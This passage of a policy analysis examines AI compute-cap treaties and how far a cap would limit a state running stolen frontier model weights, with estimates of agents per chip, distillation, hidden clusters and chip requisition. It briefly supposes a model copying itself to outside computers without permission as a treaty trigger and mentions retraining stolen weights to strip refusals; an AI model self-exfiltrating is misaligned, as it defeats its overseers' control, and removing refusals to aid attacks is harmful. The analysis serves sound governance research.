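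A cap that changes over time could reduce the pressure on governments to leave the treaty. The table shows what several rules would allow after three years, starting from world capacity of 20 million H100-equivalents. It assumes that hardware would triple each year without a cap, that tokens per chip also triple, and that the price elasticity of demand is 1.

| Rule | Hardware after three years (million H100-equivalents) | AI output (today = 1) | Token price compared with no cap |
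|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 540 | 729 | Same |
| Extra permits for sale at $20,000 a year | 180 | 243 | 3 times |
| Hardware limit grows 50% a year | 68 | 91 | 8 times |
| Fixed hardware limit | 20 | 27 | 27 times |
| Hardware limit falls so that output doubles each year | 6 | 8 | 91 times |
| Hardware limit falls so that output stays constant | 0.7 | 1 | 729 times |

On these assumptions, a rule that halves the world's AI output also doubles the price of what remains, so tightening the rule to increase protection also increases the reward for breaking it. With an elasticity of 2, the fixed limit would make tokens about 5 times as expensive rather than 27 times.

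A treaty could raise the limit by a set percentage each year, so companies could plan data centres years ahead. If the limit grew by 50 per cent a year, the price gap would double annually instead of tripling. If the gain from leaving the treaty grew at the same rate as the gap, the country in the earlier example would have reason to leave after 4.3 years instead of 2.7. But the world would have over three times as much AI output after three years as under a fixed limit. Governments would also have to choose the schedule before they knew how dangerous later models would be, and stopping the increases would require a new agreement.

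A treaty could lower the hardware limit as chips and software improve. Without this adjustment the limit would become obsolete, as the quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule would have, but the adjustment would also make the treaty harder to keep. Holding output constant would require countries to shut down about 96 per cent of today's capacity within three years. A compromise would adjust for only part of the improvement, for example by letting output double each year. This would provide less protection, since output would reach eight times today's level after three years, and it would still require deep cuts in hardware. Governments would also disagree about how much efficiency had improved, because the best evidence would come from companies that benefit from a low estimate.

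The treaty body could set a **price ceiling** by selling extra permits at a fixed price to any country. At $20,000 per chip per year, countries would start buying after about a year, and from then on the world's hardware would stay at about a third of its uncapped level. Governments would know the highest price they might pay, which would remove much of their reason to leave. But the treaty would no longer set a firm limit on capacity, and the country most determined to build a large AI force could buy as many permits as it could afford. The treaty body could keep some protection by selling only a fixed reserve of extra permits, as the carbon market of the north-eastern US states does, but prices would rise again once the reserve ran out.

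Members could meet every two years to set a new limit based on the latest evidence. The Montreal Protocol lets a two-thirds majority tighten existing controls on a chemical, and the change binds every member without new ratification. Great powers would probably insist on a veto over an AI cap, so the treaty would have to say what happens when they disagree. If the old limit stays in force, it becomes a fixed cap again. If it lapses, any power with a veto can end the treaty by refusing to agree. Protection would also be weaker around each review, because countries might prepare for a higher limit before anyone had approved it.

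Reviews can also take too long. In December 2012, governments agreed on a second round of Kyoto targets for 2013 to 2020, but the agreement only entered into force on the last day of 2020. AI hardware that triples each year would grow more than 6,000-fold in eight years.

Governments could agree on a cap now but activate it only after a specified event, such as a model copying itself to outside computers without permission. They would give up little until they had evidence of danger. But the cap would not protect anyone before the event, which could itself be the catastrophe. If the event happened after two years, the world would have 180 million H100-equivalents, and returning to 20 million would mean switching off eight in every nine. A freeze at the existing level would be easier to accept, but it would leave all 180 million running.

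Governments would also need to agree on whether the event had happened. The company responsible for the model would often have the best evidence, which its government might want to hide. The US–China incident channel raises the same difficulty. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. A triggered cap would need these arrangements and a register of chips in place before the event, so that governments could apply the limit quickly.

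## Would a cap constrain a state running a stolen frontier model?

A cap would limit how widely a state could use a stolen frontier model but would not stop the state from using it. On simple assumptions, sixteen chips could run a very large model for about 300 AI agents at once, and 100,000 chips could run it for about two million. A country with a cap of one or two million chips would therefore have more than enough to use the stolen model for espionage, cyberattacks or weapons research. The cap would matter more if the state wanted the model to do a large share of the work in its economy or carry out AI research on a vast scale.

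### What theft saves

Whoever steals a model's weights doesn't have to train the model or do the research that came first. Epoch AI finds that AI developers use most of their computing for research experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which can borrow ideas from stronger rivals, use much more for experiments than for final training runs. Theft also saves time, since a company that knew exactly how a rival had built its model might still need three months to train its own.

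Stolen weights do not come with the training data, the training software or the lessons from failed experiments. A state that stole them could train the model further, for example to remove its refusals to help with attacks, but would have to do its own research to build a successor. The stolen model would also lose its advantage as the state's own models improved. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from a non-profit that gives career advice, puts China's best models about six and a half months behind American ones. If that gap held, Chinese companies would match a new American model about half a year later without stealing it.

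A state that steals a model still needs chips to run it. According to leaked remarks reported in Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. With a stolen model, he would not need the 200,000 chips for training, but his 16,000 chips would still limit how many copies he could run.

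### Theft and distillation so far

A thief who takes a model's weights can run exactly the same model as its developer. A company without the weights can imitate a rival's model through distillation, in which it sends the model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers also legitimately distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

The main American accusations against Chinese companies concern distillation. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says it identified the companies from network addresses and data attached to the requests. When Anthropic released a new model during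 MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

OpenAI made a similar accusation to the House Select Committee on China. According to the online journal Just Security, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

The US government followed in April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation in a memo quoted in TechRadar's *'We will be taking action to protect American innovation'*. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting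 billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. In one of the more recent examples, Z.AI collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025. In CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson calls the accusations "unfounded" and credits China's progress to self-reliance. Even if the accusations are true, they don't show how much distillation helped. Transformer points out that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of its Kimi K3 model's ability came from distillation rather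 than from its own engineers.

Criminals have stolen AI models, but the known cases do not involve frontier developers' model weights. In early 2026, Google's threat analysts said they had not seen state-backed hacking groups attack frontier models directly, according to iAfrica's *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025*. In September, they described several thefts of companies' own AI models, source code and research. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that the victims included technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical and media organisations. In one case, intruders took a healthcare organisation's AI models and drug research and demanded a ransom, according to ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*.

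Thieves also breached Fireworks AI twice in October 2026. The company runs models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the thieves reached datasets and other AI-related data. *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (UNN), citing Bloomberg, adds that they had access to some partly built models.

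Two searches of news coverage found no confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights. That is weak evidence that none has happened, because a government that had stolen a model would want to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not know about it.

Frontier developers can be hacked. InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026) describes how three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used Claude Opus 5 to get into OpenAI's internal code infrastructure. They entered a server through a flaw in OpenAI's public forum, then exploited a fault in its login system to take over employees' accounts. They reported the flaws to OpenAI, which paid them $6,500. InfoCity mentions no access to model weights.

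### How many copies the chips could run

Suppose a state steals a model with 2 trillion weights that uses 100 billion of them for each token. At 8 bits per weight, the file is 2 TB, small enough for a portable drive. To run the model quickly, the state has to hold all the weights in the memory of its AI chips. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of memory, so sixteen of them hold 2,256 GB. That leaves 256 GB for the agents' stored conversations.

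The H200 has the same arithmetic rate as the H100, about 990 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Each token takes two operations for each weight in use, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. At a utilisation of 20 per cent, the number of tokens sixteen chips can produce is

16 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.2 ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 15,800 tokens per second

If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, this is enough for about 317 agents, or 20 per chip. A stock of 100,000 chips could therefore run about two million agents, and the 16,000 Huawei chips that Liang could get would run about 320,000.

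Published measurements suggest that the estimate of two million agents is about right. In the SemiAnalysis tests, each GB300 produced between 1,920 and 9,228 tokens per second. The GB300 has 2.3 times the 8-bit arithmetic rate of an H200. If the test used a model with 37 billion active weights, as DeepSeek-R1 has, that is equivalent to roughly 300 to 1,500 tokens per second on an H200 running the larger stolen model. The calculation above assumes 990. At those speeds, 100,000 chips would run between 600,000 and three million agents. The conversion is rough because it assumes that speed is proportional to arithmetic rate, and because users in the test received only 35 tokens a second.

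Limited memory bandwidth would make a group of only sixteen chips slower than the calculation suggests. With 300 agents writing at once, the chips must read nearly all 2 TB of weights for every round of tokens. An H200 can read about 4.8 TB a second, so sixteen of them take 26 milliseconds, and no agent can receive more than 38 tokens a second. The operator can solve this by spreading the model over more chips, since a group of 64 reads the weights in 6.5 milliseconds.

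Long conversations reduce the number of agents much further. Memory use per token varies widely between models, but if each token takes 100 kilobytes, an agent that keeps 100,000 tokens of code and notes in context needs 10 GB. The spare memory on sixteen chips would then hold 25 such agents instead of 317.

A larger group of chips can run more agents per chip because it stores the weights only once. At 50 tokens a second, the chips have 20 milliseconds to produce each token, and 64 H200s can read about 6.1 TB in that time. The weights take up 2 TB of this, which leaves enough for about 410 long conversations. On that basis, 100,000 chips could run about 650,000 agents.

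The model may also need many more tokens per task. If it reasons for a hundred times as long, the same chips complete a hundredth as many tasks. In his Forethought essay, Ord uses the same example to show how inference scaling would reduce a new model's immediate effect. The table combines these adjustments for 100,000 H200s.

| Conversation and tokens per task | Chips in each group | Agents |
|---|---|---|
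| Short conversations | 64 | 2 million |
| 100,000-token conversations | 64 | 650,000 |
| 100,000-token conversations | 16 | 160,000, at about 34 tokens a second each |
| Short conversations, 100 times the tokens | 64 | Work of 20,000 |
| 100,000-token conversations, 100 times the tokens | 64 | Work of 6,500 |

The figures vary widely, and none includes the computation needed to read documents and code. But even the lowest would amount to a large hacking organisation.

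### Which uses a cap would limit

China has about two million H100-equivalents within its borders, so a cap based on existing stock would allow it roughly that many. The next table shows how much of that cap different uses of the stolen model would take, at 20 agents per chip. The task sizes are assumptions.

| Use | Chips | Share of a 2 million cap |
|---|---|---|
| One targeted cyber operation with 20 agents | 16 | 0.001% |
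| 700 agents attacking one large target | 48 | 0.002% |
| Attacks on 10,000 networks, with ten agents each | 5,000 | 0.25% |
| Reading 5,000 tokens of messages a day from each of a billion people | 59,000 | 3% |
| 100,000 research agents, each using 100 times the usual tokens | 500,000 | 25% |
| One agent for every ten workers in a workforce of 740 million | 3.7 million | 185% |

The first operation needs sixteen chips only because the model would not fit on fewer. Hacktron's researchers spent less than $3,000 on tokens to break into OpenAI's systems. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, $3,000 would buy 300 million tokens, which sixteen chips could produce in a little over five hours. The second operation is about the size of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

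Small groups already use AI for operations that once required a state. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes a Russian-aligned campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for exploiting software flaws. A government with a better model and a few thousand chips could do much more while staying far below a national cap.

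Mass surveillance is harder to classify. Reading the messages of a billion people would take a large data centre but only 3 per cent of the cap, and a government could use a model that needs less compute to select the messages worth closer attention. A cap low enough to prevent this would also prevent almost all other inference.

Automated AI research is more likely to reach the cap. Transformer reports that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek has in total. Research agents also need chips to run the experiments they design, and a cap on all AI computing would count those chips too. A state could still give research priority over commercial use, but each additional agent would leave less compute for experiments.

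The cap would most clearly constrain economy-wide use. Two million chips could run about 40 million agents if conversations were short, or about one for every 18 workers in China, but only about 13 million if conversations were long. A state that wanted the stolen model to do much of its office work would have to use smaller models for most of that work or leave the treaty.

### What stolen weights are worth without more chips

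Ord argues that growing use of inference makes stolen weights less valuable. In the Forethought essay, he imagines that training compute stops growing from one model to the next while the inference spent on each task grows a hundredfold. Theft then saves only the cost of training a model to a fixed standard, which he says has been falling about fourfold a year. The thief still has to pay for inference, which would cost far more than training at the scale on which companies use leading models.

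Ord (2025) later softened the claim. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, he says that inference scaling would only "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights. He also makes an exception for thieves who want high performance on a few tasks, such as finding information that would help them get chemical or biological weapons. More inference could help these thieves because it would let more models reach the necessary standard.

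The exception covers most of what a government would want to do secretly with a stolen frontier model. If the targeted operation in the table needed a hundred times as many tokens, it would take about 100 chips instead of 16, a tiny share of the total for a country with two million chips.

For large-scale uses, a cap strengthens Ord's argument. He treats inference as a cost, and a rich government can pay a high cost. Once the government reaches its cap, however, it cannot add chips at any price unless it can buy another country's allowance. If each task then took a hundred times as many tokens, 40 million agents would do the work of only 400,000.

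Ord's argument also depends on training reaching a plateau. If developers keep improving their models by training them for longer, thieves save more with each new model they steal. Some gains from training can also reduce the inference a task needs, which would let a thief do more with the same chips.

Policy researcher Lennart Heim makes a related argument about China in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He compares AI systems to employees and says the number a country can employ depends directly on its computing capacity. He says the United States has roughly ten times as much capacity as China, but his chart shows the United States with 77 per cent of the world total and China with 12 per cent, a ratio of about six. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at 16.

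Heim argues that China could match the best American model and still be unable to use its own as widely. The same would be true if China stole the American model. He expected Chinese models to catch up in 2025, which was too early if they still trail by six months, but his argument does not depend on the date.

Heim also explains that a shortage of chips does not prevent China from training competitive models, because it can give enough of its computing to a few important projects. Similarly, a cap on running models would limit the total number of AI workers in a country, but its government could still put the first few million wherever it liked.

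### Smaller versions of the stolen model

The thief could reduce the hardware the model needs. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 would halve the file to 1 TB, so it would fit on eight H200s, but would usually cost the model some accuracy. The thief could also distil the stolen model into a smaller one. Having the weights makes this easier, because the developer cannot cut off access or, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend for suspected distillers, subtly alter the model's answers.

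DeepSeek-R1 shows what distillation can save. Epoch AI compares its scores with those of smaller models trained on its answers:

| Model | Memory for weights at 8 bits | Active weights per token | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 GB | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion version | 32 GB | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| 14-billion version | 14 GB | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
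| 7-billion version | 7 GB | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| 1.5-billion version | 1.5 GB | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion version needs about a twentieth of the memory but almost as much arithmetic for each token. A thief would need far fewer chips to run it at all, but a cap on arithmetic would allow barely more agents. The 14-billion version cuts arithmetic by a factor of 2.6 and loses 10 to 12 percentage points on these tests. The losses grow quickly in smaller versions.

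Scores on a few tests may also make distilled models look better than they are. Epoch AI suspects that developers optimise them for particular benchmarks, and notes that OpenAI's small models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. It would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. It guesses from patchy evidence that distillation can let the same amount of computing do several times as much.

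If the state could cut the stolen model to a fifth of its size with little loss, 100,000 chips would run ten million agents instead of two million. A cap of two million chips would then allow about 200 million agents, more than enough to give one to every fourth worker in China. Compression is a serious weakness in a cap even without theft, because the original developer could also compress the model, and anyone with a good open model could compress theirs.

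A state could also use the small model for routine work and save the full one for difficult tasks, such as finding new flaws in software. Those tasks would need only a small part of the allowance.

### Taking over commercial chips in a crisis

Most of a country's AI chips normally serve companies and their customers, but the government could take them over in a crisis, so it may have more capacity available than it appears to. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders first. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property. China could run about four million agents if it took a tenth of a two-million-chip allowance, or about 20 million if it took half.

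Running a stolen model would be technically much easier than gathering chips for training. Blablová and Rahman say that China's chips are badly placed for training frontier models partly because the industry has split them among dozens of developers. This matters less for inference, because each group of 16 or 64 chips can work alone. The government would only have to send the weights to each data centre, without moving chips or connecting distant ones.

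Sending the weights of a 2-terabyte model would take about seven and a half hours at the rate Prime Intellect sent its weights to outside contributors. Getting the stolen model to run on Chinese chips may take extra time because engineers would have to adapt it to Huawei's software, which Blablová and Rahman describe as less mature than Nvidia's. A government that had planned for a crisis could do this work in advance.

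The takeover would deprive companies of AI they had come to rely on when the economy was already under strain. Their customers might notice failures that would alert foreign intelligence agencies. The government would also be sending its most secret stolen file to many commercial sites, where an employee or foreign spies could copy it. These drawbacks would discourage a government from taking over chips for a minor operation, but probably not in a war.

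A cap on all AI computing permits this kind of reassignment because it counts chips regardless of their use. The treaty could limit the number of chips that the government and military may use, but inspectors would then have to know what each chip was being used for. The main reason to prefer a cap on all AI computing was to avoid such inspections. The only limit that would work without them is a lower total, which would restrict hospitals and firms every day to restrain a government that might never take their chips.

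### Running the model on hidden or foreign chips

A state could avoid disturbing its economy by running the stolen model on undeclared hardware. Sixteen H200s and their supporting equipment draw roughly 16 kilowatts and fit in a small room. Satellites cannot reliably find sites that draw less than about 10 megawatts, more than 600 times as much.

Sixteen H200s would not exceed the original monitoring threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but they would exceed the memory threshold that MIRI later added. The state would therefore have to declare the cluster. If it did not, inspectors would have to find the cluster but would not need to prove what it was running.

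| Undeclared H100-equivalents | Agents running the stolen model |
|---|---|
| 16 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 200,000 |
| 100,000 | 2 million |
| 1 million | 20 million |

Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough for every cyber operation in the earlier table. The state's declared chips could meanwhile serve ordinary customers and pass every inspection. A million undeclared chips, a tenth of a ten-million-chip cap, would run 20 million agents. But a hidden site would be small for economy-wide use, and also awkward, because millions of users would have to connect to it. An unexplained service with abilities far beyond any known Chinese model would itself suggest theft.

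The state could also use chips in other countries. Transformer reports Kratsios's claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. According to ynet's *גוגל*, which covers the September report by Google's analysts, a Chinese espionage group breaks into its victims' cloud accounts and installs open models there. This gives the group free computing and avoids the monitoring that companies apply to their own models.

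Neither method is ideal for a stolen frontier model. The thief would have to copy the weights to a foreign data centre to run the model there, and the owner of the chips might find the weights. An open model carries no such risk because anyone can download it. A state would probably keep its most valuable stolen model on chips it controlled. Those chips would count towards its cap if inspectors knew about them.

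### Theft under equal caps

After a state steals a frontier model, it differs from the country it stole from mainly in how many chips it has to run the model. The United States could run about 290 million agents on the model in the example with its 14.4 million H100-equivalents, while China could run about 40 million with its two million. A cap based on existing stock would preserve that seven-to-one advantage even after a theft.

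Equal caps would eventually remove the US lead in the number of copies it can run. Under the parity rule, each country could have 8.2 million H100-equivalents and run about 164 million agents. The United States would still have the better model, but if China stole it, the United States would have neither a better model nor more copies. The stolen weights would also be about four times as useful to China as with its present chips, so equal caps would give it a stronger reason to steal them.

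At first, though, a parity cap might not constrain China, because Huawei could not quickly make enough chips to fill the allowance. Until it did, export controls would do more than the treaty to limit China's use of a stolen model. The cap's main immediate effect would be on the United States, which would have to switch off 6.2 million H100-equivalents. That would leave it less able to respond to the theft, for example by running many agents to find and fix software flaws before Chinese agents could exploit them.

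Much would then depend on the treaty's terms on training. If the United States could keep training, it could replace the stolen model with a better one within months, and China would have to steal again or catch up by itself. American companies would have fewer chips for training than they have today, and chips used for training could not run models at the same time, but a single theft would still give China only a temporary gain.

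If a treaty combined equal caps with a ban on new frontier training, the gain from theft would last as long as the ban, because the stolen model would remain one of the best in the world and the United States could not train a successor. Before the ban took effect, both countries would have reason to protect their own weights much better and to try to steal the other's. American negotiators who feared theft could ask to delay equal caps until developers had secured their models, but China would have little reason to believe that the United States would ever declare them secure.
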